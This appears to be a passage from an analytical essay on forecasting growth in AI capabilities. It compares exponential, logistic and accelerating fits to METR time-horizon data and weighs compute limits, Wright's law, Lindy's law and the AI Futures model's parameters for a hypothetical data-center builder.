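$$f(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{k}\sigma(x-i\alpha)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard logistic function and $\alpha$ is the spacing. Each factor grows at a rate of about one well before its inflection point and about zero well after it. The growth rate of the product is therefore roughly the number of technologies that have not yet passed their inflection points. It starts at $k$ and falls to zero in steps.

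Growth in such a product can only slow down, but METR's horizons have grown faster since 2024 than before, so the theorem doesn't explain the data it was written to explain. The fitted model can, because it includes reasoning as the factor $1+\gamma_2 r$. This factor stays near one while $r$ is tiny, then begins to grow and adds to the pace.

### After the forecast

The single logistic soon failed. METR estimated time horizons of 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025, and 137 minutes for GPT-5, released in August, so the curve cannot have been much above two hours at its inflection point in June 2025. A logistic's ceiling is twice its value at the inflection point, which puts this one at about four hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in the same month as the paper, had an estimated time horizon of 12 hours, and even the lower end of its confidence interval, 5 hours, was above that ceiling.

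The ceiling is too low even if METR's method is changed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tests several changes on Claude Opus 4.6. Counting only the tasks that METR has kept private lowers the estimate to 7 hours 11 minutes. Other formulas for the success curve lower the original estimate by up to 35%. Correcting for noise in the human task times might lower it by 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from zero to 60%. Even a 60% cut would leave almost five hours. Several cuts together could bring the estimate for Opus 4.6 below four hours, but METR has since listed Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and its November 2026 update puts recent models at about a work week.

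The two-part model also seems to have fallen short, judging by a rough calculation. Ge and colleagues say that its forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026. If the horizon starts at GPT-5's 137 minutes and doubles every 207 days, it reaches about six hours in June 2026, at the inflection point of the reasoning curve. Both $b$ and $r$ are then at least halfway to their final values, so the horizon can at most quadruple, to about 25 hours, which is less than a 40-hour work week.

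These results refute the ceilings that Ge and colleagues fitted, but not flattening in general. The curve with a 500-hour ceiling in the illustration above fits every measurement so far, and so does a multi-part model in which a third technology has recently taken over. The weakness of the multi-part model is that someone can add another technology after each surprise. It gives a forecast only when combined with a judgment about whether another breakthrough is coming, which Ge and colleagues leave to people who know the field.

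The version for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a bolder title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still reports that the inflection point has passed, and also calls for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

### Measurement errors that bend the trend

Errors common to all models don't change the slope of the trend, but an error that grows or shrinks with capability does, and it could make a steady trend appear to accelerate or flatten.

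METR found one such error in its own code. Until March 2026, the program that fitted each model's success curve included a penalty on steep curves. The penalty raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones, which made the long-run trend too steep. Removing it cut recent horizons by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling, and had less effect on early models. The error is too small to have created the speed-up since 2024, but it is large enough to affect a curve whose bend depends on the last two or three points.

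Errors in task length are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' own estimates within a factor of four. The tasks labeled longest are likely to have those labels partly because someone overestimated them, which inflates the horizons of the best models and exaggerates recent growth. However, Kwa and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. METR counts only successful human attempts, and on long tasks more than half often fail. The successful attempts are probably the quick ones, so long tasks may take longer than their labels suggest, and recent growth may be faster than it looks. Neither study shows which bias is larger.

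Recent time-horizon estimates also depend on few tasks. According to *How to game the METR plot*, METR had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the best models of 2025 fell. Much of Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour time horizon comes from a handful of public research-engineering tasks on which it did far better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts the usual error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for models near the limit of the task set. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, but the paper still advises against caring whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. Competing curves often differ by only that much.

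### Epoch AI's tests on later data

In the eight-curve comparison mentioned at the start, Epoch AI scored each curve on data it had not yet been fitted to. It used four capability measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems. The slowest curve was a single straight line. Two others were broken lines, one with a break at a date chosen by the fitting program and one with separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models. The remaining five bent upward, ranging from a line with a slight logarithmic bend to a hyperbola.

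For each measure, Epoch AI fitted the curves to an early part of the record, compared their predictions with the next six months of data, added one more AI model to the early part, and repeated this until the data ran out. It then dropped individual points, or blocks of a tenth of the data, to see which other curves could plausibly have ranked first.

Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted best on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started at a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models. But several of the upward-bending curves predicted almost as well on each measure, and they imply different growth rates from now on. So progress may have sped up once to a new steady pace, or it may still be speeding up.

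On WeirdML V2, a single straight line predicted best. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted the benchmark's conditions, which allow a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The benchmark also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real change of pace. The three measures that did speed up focus heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, so the speed-up may not extend to work that is harder to check.

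The three measures are also not three independent confirmations. Lewis's *General capability* suggests that a shared measurement flaw could have produced the speed-up in both the ECI and METR's horizons, because developers build their models with such benchmarks in mind. There are also few separate trials, since only four non-overlapping six-month periods fit between January 2024, when Epoch AI's first fit to METR's data ended, and April 2026, when its report came out.

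None of Epoch AI's eight curves has a ceiling. Epoch AI chose them to find out whether progress had sped up, and five could not have bent downward even if the data had. Only the two broken lines could have shown a slowdown. The study is good evidence against a single steady pace since 2023, but it did not test acceleration against a logistic curve. Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic but did not test it on later data. Neither study, then, compared how well accelerating and logistic curves predict later data, which is the comparison someone building a data center would most want.

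### What held-out tests can decide

Later data can rule out a curve that makes a definite and wrong prediction, as they did with the four-hour ceiling. They can also correct a slope, but slowly. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 207 days over the long run and 143 days for 2024 alone. Starting from o3's 110 minutes, these give about 5 and 8 hours for February 2026. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 was closer to the faster trend, but its confidence interval started at 5 hours, so it did little to settle which trend was right. By November 2026, the two trends had reached about 13 and 30 hours, and METR's work-week figure made the slower one look clearly too slow. By then, 19 months after o3, a builder who had relied on the slower trend in April 2025 would have had a site nearly finished.

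A six-month test can do little to distinguish curves that separate later. In the illustration, the three cases are still within 10% of each other after six months, a difference far smaller than the measurement error. To test a 24-month forecast in late 2026, researchers would have to fit the curves to data ending in late 2024. At that point, o1-preview was the only reasoning model among the record-setters that Ge and colleagues used, so there was no trend in reasoning models to extend. The test would also give only one result, because an earlier 24-month test would have to start from the very few models measured before 2023.

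Held-out tests also compare only the curves that someone thought to include. In Epoch AI's comparison, a separate line for reasoning models came first on three of the four measures. Epoch AI could not have drawn that line if it had run the comparison in August 2024, a month before o1-preview was released.

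## Why past data do not reveal what drives the trend

Even if later data showed which curve is right, forecasters might still not know why progress follows it. Two people can agree that the time horizon doubles every four months and disagree about whether it would keep doing so if chips ran short. Although that disagreement doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know where an undisturbed trend will stand in 2028, it matters to a regulator considering a limit on training compute, because the limit would change one of the inputs to progress. For decisions like the regulator's, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends forecasts that answer conditional questions, such as how timelines would change under different levels of investment.

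### Moore's law and Wright's law

The classic example comes from manufacturing. Under the general form of Moore's law, the cost of a product falls exponentially with time. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, cost falls as a power of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. The usual explanation for Wright's law is that manufacturers learn by doing.

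If production grows exponentially, the two laws predict the same data, as Devendra Sahal pointed out. Let $c$ be the cost of a unit, $x$ cumulative production and $t$ time. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
c &= c_0\,e^{-mt} \\
x &= x_0\,e^{gt}, \quad\text{so}\quad t = \frac{1}{g}\ln\frac{x}{x_0} \\
c &= c_0\left(\frac{x}{x_0}\right)^{-m/g}
\end{aligned}$$

The top line is Moore's law and the bottom line is Wright's law, with the exponent $m/g$.

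Suppose $m$ is 0.1 and $g$ is 0.2 per year, so that cost falls by about 10% a year and cumulative production grows by about 22%. The exponent is then one half. Cumulative production doubles every three and a half years, and cost falls by 29% with each doubling. If production causes the fall, a government that buys enough extra units to double cumulative production gets the 29% reduction early. If cost falls with time for other reasons, the government gets only the extra units, which it could have bought for 29% less by waiting three and a half years.

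*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested both laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data each. Wright's law did slightly better in repeated held-out tests, but the differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between the laws. For almost every technology, cumulative production had grown roughly exponentially, and the fitted Wright exponents were close to $m/g$.

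Even the small advantage of Wright's law is hard to interpret. The law predicts cost at a given level of production, so the test used actual production figures for later years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Nagy and colleagues also tried a formula that includes both time and cumulative production. It fitted past data well but predicted so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. They took this as a sign that learning is hard to separate from outside progress.

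### Wartime production as a natural experiment

Falling costs can also raise production, because people buy more when prices are lower. In the example above, suppose that production has no effect on cost. Cost falls by 10% a year because of outside progress, demand rises by 1% for every 1% fall in price, and demand would grow by another 10% a year even at constant prices. Production then grows at the same rate as before, and a chart of cost against cumulative production again shows a 29% fall per doubling. But a production subsidy based on that chart would not lower cost.

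To separate the causes, researchers need a period when production changed for reasons unrelated to cost and did not grow smoothly. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) uses American military production in the Second World War. The armed forces ordered what the fighting required, with little regard to price, and orders rose steeply and later fell. Ford's output of M-20 armored cars, for example, peaked at 400 a month in September 1943, dropped sharply by the following spring and never fully recovered. The labor needed per car kept falling even as output fell. This is evidence against the monthly rate of production as the main cause, but it is consistent with either cumulative production or the passage of time. To separate those two, Lafond and colleagues compared many products whose output had risen and fallen in different ways.

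They estimated how much of the average fall in cost came from a time trend common to all the products in a dataset. The share was 33% for the labor needed to make 152 types of aircraft, ships and vehicles, 60% for the unit costs of 523 military products, and 54% for seven indices of contract prices. They concluded that experience and outside progress mattered about equally. If the split were equal in the example, doubling cumulative production would reduce cost by 16%, a little over half the reduction Wright's law implies.

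"Experience" here covers everything that grows with cumulative production, possibly including research, for which the study had no monthly data. The effect also differed widely between products. In the contract prices, the effect disappeared when each category had its own time trend, although the margin of error was wide enough to include the original estimate.

### Compute as the cause of longer horizons

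AI forecasters have the same problem but no comparable experiment. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, training data and research staff have grown and algorithms have improved. If all of them grow exponentially, the time horizon can be written as a power of any one of them, just as cost can be written as a power of cumulative production.

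Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which compute drives everything. The horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find. Efficiency can then keep growing at a steady rate only if the compute for experiments keeps growing too. If training and experimental compute both grow at the rate $g_C$, the horizon eventually grows at the rate

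$$g_h = \gamma\,(1+\eta)\,g_C$$

A 1% increase in training compute raises the horizon by $\gamma\%$, and a 1% increase in experimental compute raises efficiency by $\eta\%$ in the long run. If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves.

To check the direct effect, $\gamma$, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share their algorithms but differ in training compute. The logarithm of the horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute over about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated $\gamma$ at 0.454, so ten times the compute would make the horizon 2.8 times as long. They inferred the Qwen horizons from other benchmarks and consider two families too few to be decisive.

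This comparison provides no information about $\eta$, because the algorithms did not change. They estimate that algorithms have improved by a factor of about 3.5 a year. If training compute grew fourfold a year, about half of the horizon's growth came directly from compute and half from algorithms. If compute growth then dropped to twofold a year, which is half the rate on a log scale, the horizon would also grow half as fast in their model. But if algorithms would have improved at the same pace anyway, the horizon's growth would slow by only about a quarter. The choice between these two answers resembles the choice between Wright's law and Moore's law. The factor of 3.5 is what remains of the horizon's growth after subtracting the part due to compute, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 37.

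With human researchers added to the model, halving compute growth reduced growth in the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. Staff growth could offset little of the loss because OpenAI's staff had grown only 1.6-fold a year.

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's projections of its compute spending, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, AI reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033, compared with 2029 on the simple trend. At 80% success, the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for more distant milestones because more of the remaining progress falls in the slow period. If extra compute brings diminishing returns, which their data weakly support, a one-week horizon comes seven years later than on the simple trend, instead of two.

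Models have since improved faster than these dates implied. In its November 2026 update, METR estimated that recent models had a time horizon of about a work week, two doublings short of a month. Even at the old pace of one doubling every 207 days, models would reach a one-month horizon around the start of 2028, before the projected slowdown has had much effect.

The assumption of a fixed ratio between the growth rates of compute and horizons also looks doubtful. In the OpenAI data used for the model, the two grew at nearly the same rate. Horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year, but Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold. Cheaper computation does not close the gap, since performance in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year while hardware costs doubled, so a dollar bought only about 25%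 more each year. Either something other than compute has sped up, or developers have found a more productive use for their compute.

### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

*METR Time Horizons* suggests that developers found a more productive use for training compute, reinforcement learning, and that the resulting speedup cannot last. Suppose, with invented numbers, that total training compute grows fourfold a year and reinforcement learning starts with 1% of it. If developers raise that share to 10% after one year and 100% after two, the compute for reinforcement learning grows fortyfold in each of those years. After that, it can grow only as fast as the total, fourfold a year. In practice the limit comes sooner, because other training needs compute too.

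If this explains the break in trend around reasoning models, growth should begin to slow in 2026 and return to the older pace in 2027. The horizon would still be about ten times as long as if it had grown at the older pace throughout, because it would have doubled every 3.5 months for two years.

A commenter on the essay thought that METR's horizons at the 80% success level had returned to their earlier slope after o3, an early sign of fading, though only a few models had come out since then. Later results at the 50% level show no slowdown. METR's estimates rose from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra in September, one doubling every four months. This is weak evidence because the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is wide, but the ECI also shows no slowdown. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5,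 released by OpenAI 13 months earlier. That is almost 15 points a year, slightly faster than the trend since 2024.

The predicted return to the old pace could still come in 2027. Even if it doesn't, the explanation of the earlier speed-up could be right, because another source of progress, such as AI help with research, could have taken over as reinforcement learning faded. The essay also mentions the philosopher Toby Ord's view that the main driver of recent gains was inference scaling, which means giving a model more compute while it works on a task. A boost from inference scaling would also fade, but it would be limited by the cost of running models, and a larger training budget would not remove that limit.

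### Compute and research labor

If compute growth slows, more research labor might make up for some of the loss, especially once AI systems can supply the labor. How much depends on the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, which measures how easily one input can replace another. With equal weights on research compute $R$ and labor $N$, the standard formula for research effort is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}R^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}N^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

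Suppose labor and compute both start at 1, and labor then increases a hundredfold. If $\sigma$ is 2, research effort rises about thirtyfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, it rises by a factor of 1.98, and no amount of labor could more than double it. So when $\sigma$ is below 1, compute would soon limit research even with an unlimited supply of AI researchers. When $\sigma$ is above 1, AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement on existing hardware, provided new ideas do not become harder to find too quickly.

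Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If companies use much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, the two inputs are good substitutes. Compute became much cheaper and companies used far more of it, which gave an estimate of 2.58.

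They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at nearly the scale of its largest models, because small experiments may not show what works in a large model. The largest models grew so quickly that the price of a near-full-scale experiment rose faster than wages, even though computation became cheaper. The new estimate was −0.10. The economic model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that labor cannot replace experiments at all.

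The data are too weak to show which of these answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research compute, so they set it at a third of training compute for every company and year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In the version with large experiments, training compute therefore appears on both sides of the equation, and the estimate of $\sigma$ depends only on how headcount varied with prices and training compute. The headcounts also include employees who do no research.

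Others have argued the question without such estimates. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which calls itself a rough research note, concludes there is a good chance that compute would not hold back this kind of self-improvement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) distinguishes between possible shortages of compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers, and a shortage of human labor, which could arise if AI systems can do only part of the research.

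### When inputs could run short

Money may be the nearest limit. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. The companies would then have to borrow, raise money from investors or use their reserves.

In September 2025, Epoch AI argued that compute growth would slow because investors want returns before they fund the next expansion, and larger projects take longer to produce them. It estimated that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of lead time. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would then arrive around 2035, five years later than if the trend continued. OpenAI's spending growth has not slowed so far. The forecast started from growth of 2.2-fold a year, and Epoch AI's figure for November 2026 is threefold.

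The supply of chips is growing more slowly than the leading developers' spending. According to Epoch AI, the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Developers can outgrow the supply for a while by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their compute grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.5-fold, a 25% share would reach 100% in about three years, so their growth would have to slow by 2028 unless chip production sped up.

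Longer training runs have also contributed to compute growth. Epoch AI found that training time for leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months are probably not worthwhile. If this trend continues, developers will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Once runs stop getting longer, compute growth of fivefold a year would slow to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster.

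The largest data centers may fall behind their trend at about the same time. The capacity of the largest one has doubled every seven months since August 2024. But the plans Epoch AI had listed by June 2026 include no site larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 (equivalent in computing power to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips) until October 2027. A Google site is then due to reach 2 million, about half of what the trend implies, though new plans could fill the gap. Power is a longer-term constraint. If the trend in AI supercomputers continues, the largest will need 9 gigawatts in 2030, and a very large power plant takes two to three years to build.

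In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and would grow by only 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the available data, but training sets were then growing almost fourfold a year, so that would cover less than one year of growth. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that progress will slow after 2028, citing the limited supply of natural text, slower compute growth and uncertain returns to reinforcement learning.

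Several of these limits could therefore take effect by the time the builder's data center opens in 2028. In the illustration that starts at 16 hours, the steady case reaches 128 hours in month 12. Suppose compute growth then drops from fourfold to twofold a year. If compute drives everything, the horizon reaches about 360 hours in month 24. If algorithms keep improving at their old pace, it reaches about 590 hours, and if compute hardly matters, about 1,020. The lowest figure assumes no ceiling but is close to the 340 hours of the flattening case, so nobody could tell a compute shortage from an approaching ceiling by measuring the horizon in month 24. By month 36 the difference would be clear, with about 1,020 hours under the shortage and 470 under the ceiling.

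## Choosing prior weights for the curves

The builder in the illustration has to order its site long before month 36, so it needs a probability for each case now. The data can supply only part of that probability, and Bayes' rule shows which part. For two curves $A$ and $B$ and data $D$,

$$\frac{P(A\mid D)}{P(B\mid D)} = \frac{P(D\mid A)}{P(D\mid B)}\times\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}$$

The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the data are under $A$ than under $B$. The second is the odds before considering the data. If both curves predict the data equally well, the likelihood ratio is one and the odds don't change. A forecaster who starts out thinking steady growth is three times as likely as acceleration will still think so afterwards, and a colleague who starts with the opposite odds will keep those. More data won't bring their odds closer until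 the curves predict different results.

Data can still lower the weight of a whole family of curves by eliminating some of its members. Suppose a forecaster initially gave even odds to steady growth and flattening, and thought that if growth flattened, the ceiling was equally likely to be 3, 30, 300, 3,000 or 30,000 hours. A horizon of 40 hours rules out the two lowest ceilings. The other three fit about as well as the exponential, so the data were about three fifths as likely under flattening as under steady growth, and the probability of flattening falls from 50% to about 37.5%. A forecaster who had placed every possible ceiling at 300 hours or more would have no reason to change the odds.

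### Simplicity

Many analysts prefer the curve with the fewest parameters. A common way to put a number on that preference is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which the statistician Gideon Schwarz introduced in 1978:

$$\text{BIC} = k\ln n - 2\ln \hat L$$

Here $k$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of data points, and $\hat L$ the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the curve. Lower scores are better. An extra parameter adds $\ln n$ to the score, so it lowers the score overall only if it makes the data more than $\sqrt n$ times as probable. For the 12 frontier models that Kwa and colleagues had, that threshold is about 3.5. If an exponential and a logistic curve, which has one more parameter, fit those models equally well, BIC favors the exponential by 3.5 to 1. Starting from even odds, that gives the exponential a probability of 78%. An analyst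 who counted 2,000 task attempts as the data points would get odds of 45 to 1 from the same fits.

Schwarz derived BIC's penalty by approximating a curve's average likelihood over all the parameter values it allows, not by assuming that the world is simple. A flexible curve allows many values, and if the data rule most of them out, its average likelihood is lower. But the approximation assumes that the data narrow the parameter to a small range, and data from far below a ceiling leave a wide range of ceilings possible. In the example above, the ceilings from 300 hours up all fit about equally well, so a forecaster who considered only those would have a likelihood ratio of one and no basis for BIC's factor of 3.5.

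A forecaster can still favor simple curves based on experience. For example, the formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past costs well but forecast later costs badly. This is a reason to be cautious about elaborate curves, but it doesn't determine which curves count as simple.

On the axis that shows $h^{-0.152}$, the accelerating case has only two parameters, today's horizon and the date at which it becomes infinite, so BIC would penalize it no more than the steady case. The exponent $-0.152$ is arguably a third parameter, since it assumes that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and someone who tried many exponents before choosing this one should count it. The exponential's logarithmic axis is better justified, because growth by a constant percentage is common and easy to explain. That justification depends on what causes growth, and counting parameters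 cannot replace it. The choice of horizontal axis matters too, because a line that is straight against the calendar bends when plotted against compute if compute has not grown at a constant rate.

### How long trends last

A forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of a trend can still use its age to estimate how long it will last. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, the blogger Scott Alexander recommends doing this with Lindy's law, which says that a process should be expected to continue for about as long as it has already lasted. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which makes it seven years old, and estimates a 22% chance that the trend ends within two years.

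The figure follows from an assumption that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made popular in 1993. If we come upon a trend at a random moment in its life, the share of that life already over is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. A trend of age $t$ lasts at least $s$ more years if this share is no greater than $t/(t+s)$, so

$$P(\text{at least } s \text{ more years}) = \frac{t}{t+s}$$

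With $t=7$ and $s=2$, the chance of lasting is 7/9, or 78%, and the chance of ending sooner is 22%.

Alexander describes the seven further years as an average in one passage and as a median in another. Only the median is right under this formula. The probability falls to one half when $s$ equals $t$, but the mean is infinite because the few trends that last extremely long raise it without limit. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) shows that expected remaining life is proportional to age only if lifetimes follow a power law with an exponent above 2. Gott's formula corresponds to an exponent of exactly 2. If the trend had an average of seven more years left, the exponent would be 3, and the chance of its ending within two years would be 40%.

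The starting date matters as much. Alexander's rule counts from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's record appears to have a break in 2024. Counting from that break, the trend is two and a half years old and has a 44% chance of ending within two years. Counting from the deep learning breakthroughs of 2012 lowers the chance to about 12%. To choose between these dates, a forecaster has to decide which changes count as a new trend, which is close to the question the rule was supposed to answer.

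A steady trend can end by accelerating or by flattening. The rule also doesn't give the odds of each, so the builder still has to divide the 22% or 44% between them.

Gott thought of the rule in 1969 at the Berlin Wall, which was then eight years old and stood for another 20. The physicist Carlton Caves objected to the rule itself in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000), granting that the idea contains some truth but denying that it works universally. He returned to it in *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008). The random-moment assumption is reasonable for someone who doesn't know a thing's age, but once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long such things last in general. If $w(T)$ is the distribution of total lifetimes, the probability of exactly $s$ further years at age $t$ is proportional to $w(t+s)$. Gott's formula follows if $w$ falls as $1/T^2$.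 Human lifetimes don't follow that pattern, so a 70-year-old does not have an even chance of reaching 140.

Nobody has a collection of AI-like trends from which to estimate $w$, but forecasters do have some relevant knowledge. Several of the input limits described earlier could take effect by 2028, so there is reason to put the chance of a change within two years above 22%. Alexander accepts the principle of using such knowledge, since he prefers a good understanding of the process when one is available. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027*, also treats the law as a rule of thumb. In *AI Futures Model* (2025), the group extends METR's trend by a few years with some confidence, but says it would not confidently extend the trend by thirty.

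### Past predictions of a plateau

Alexander also collects cases in which forecasters expected a trend to level off too soon. Year after year, he writes, the *World Energy Outlook* projected that solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly expected falling birth rates to flatten out, but in many countries they kept falling. His top example is the plateau that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's time horizons. He also includes one trend that did stop, the airspeed record. It rose through three or four generations of engines and then stayed at about 3,500 kilometers an hour, because nobody had enough reason to develop anything faster.

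Alexander chose the first three cases because the forecasters were wrong, so the cases show that people sometimes call plateaus too early, but not how often. To find out how often, someone would have to list trends that were growing on some past date, without looking at what happened next, and count how many leveled off within two years, five years and so on. The solar projections also need care because the International Energy Agency, which publishes them, presents them as scenarios under stated policies, not as forecasts.

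Counting failed forecasts can mislead even when nobody has cherry-picked the cases. If an analyst predicts every year that a trend will end within the year, and it ends after 20 years, the record contains 19 failures and one success. That record is a good reason to doubt that the trend will end in any particular year, but not to doubt that it will end eventually.

Selection can also come from what people choose to record. Technologies that grew quickly for three years and then stalled rarely have a well-known chart. The 62 technologies that Nagy and colleagues studied all had at least ten years of data, so short-lived ones were probably underrepresented. A builder can reasonably conclude from these cases that "it has to stop sometime" is a poor argument for expecting a trend to flatten by 2028. A specific limit with a date, such as a shortage of chips or power, is a better argument.

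### The infinite-horizon argument

The case for acceleration depends on what the time horizon measures. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project explains it in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, who worked at METR when they recorded it. Lifland expects AI systems eventually to outperform the best humans at tasks of every length. Such a system would pass more than half of the tasks at any length, so its 50% time horizon would be infinite. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so the horizon would have to grow faster than exponentially at some point. Lifland thinks a gradual acceleration is more plausible than a sudden jump.

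He also argues that someone who can complete a 100-year project needs few new skills for a 500-year project, because they must already be good at planning, noticing mistakes and changing course. Going from one-minute to five-minute tasks requires many separate pieces of knowledge. If AI systems acquire skills at a constant rate, later doublings should come faster. But one could argue the reverse for systems that learn from examples, because examples of year-long projects are much scarcer than examples of five-minute tasks.

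The main argument also depends on how one defines the horizon. METR records whether an AI system succeeds, not whether it does better than a person. A system with a 1% chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work has an even chance of getting through 69 hours of such work without one. Halving the error rate doubles that figure, so the horizon could keep doubling at a steady pace as long as the error rate kept halving, and it would stay finite while any chance of a fatal mistake remained.

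Filan raises a related problem with counting only successful human attempts. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a kind of task in an hour, and an AI system succeeds at 30% of such tasks. The system is far better at them than most people, but its 50% horizon is less than an hour. Lifland prefers a definition that assumes the human eventually finishes and requires the AI system to be at least as efficient. The argument works better on that definition, but METR's data do not measure horizons that way.

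Even if the horizon becomes infinite one day, the argument doesn't show when. Filan asked why it should happen in 2027 rather than 2053, and Lifland agreed that the difficulty of setting the curve's shape is one of the method's two biggest limitations. A horizon that doubled steadily until 2045 and then shot up would fit the argument as well as one that is accelerating now.

A sharp rise could also come from the way progress is measured. If chess programs were measured by how long a grandmaster would have to think about each move to beat them, the figure would have gone to infinity once no grandmaster could win with any amount of time, even if the programs' playing strength was still improving at its usual pace. The builder sells useful work, so this kind of acceleration would matter less to it than one caused by AI systems speeding up research.

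### The parameter that sets the pace

The AI Futures model expresses the shape of the curve in a single parameter, the "doubling difficulty growth factor", here $d$. The model relates the time horizon to effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms and data. If one doubling of the horizon requires $c$ factors of ten in effective compute, the next requires $cd$, the one after that $cd^2$, and so on. When $d$ is 1, growth is exponential in effective compute. Below 1 it is faster, and above 1 it is slower. For $n$ doublings, the total is

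$$c\,(1+d+\dots+d^{\,n-1}) = c\,\frac{1-d^{\,n}}{1-d}$$

when $d$ is not 1, and $cn$ when it is.

We can isolate the effect of $d$ by assuming that effective compute grows at a constant rate and that the horizon's next doubling takes four months. A horizon of 40 hours must double about 13 times to reach the 125-year milestone for fully automated coding.

| $d$ | First two doublings (months) | All 13 doublings (months) |
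|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 7.4 | 23 |
| 0.92 | 7.7 | 33 |
| 1.00 | 8.0 | 52 |
| 1.08 | 8.3 | 86 |

After two doublings, the fastest and slowest versions are less than a month apart. By the end they are more than five years apart.

The full model also includes limits on compute and the help that AI gives to research, but it is just as sensitive to the choice of curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, reports in AI Futures Project's account of the model that a pure exponential, with his other settings unchanged, delays full automation of coding by five years, to 2034. If he also uses the recent doubling time of about four months, the date is 2030. A main author of the time-horizon study, writing for METR, thinks the infinite-horizon argument is good. But he notes that plausible values of the parameter that sets the curve's shape put the same milestone anywhere between 2028 and 2050,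 and that there is little data on this parameter.

Lifland set the parameter $d$ mostly by intuition. He told AXRP that he first wrote down how hard he thought various jumps in task length would be, without looking at what his answers implied for $d$, and then chose the value that matched them best. He also gave a little weight to how well the curve fitted the past. He was uneasy about doing even that, because his belief in eventual acceleration, which is a prior in Bayesian terms, is "not really sensitive" to past data.

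The original *AI 2027* model gave 45% to exponential growth, 45% to faster growth and 10% to slower growth. Lifland thought that growth should probably be faster than exponential, but he saw little empirical support and knew that many people disagreed, so he weighted the two equally. He now gives 90% to faster growth and 10% to everything else. The builder cannot use that 90% directly for its accelerating case, because Lifland's curves measure growth against effective compute and the builder's measure it against calendar time. If compute growth slowed, a horizon that grew faster than exponentially with effective compute could still take the same number of months to double each time.

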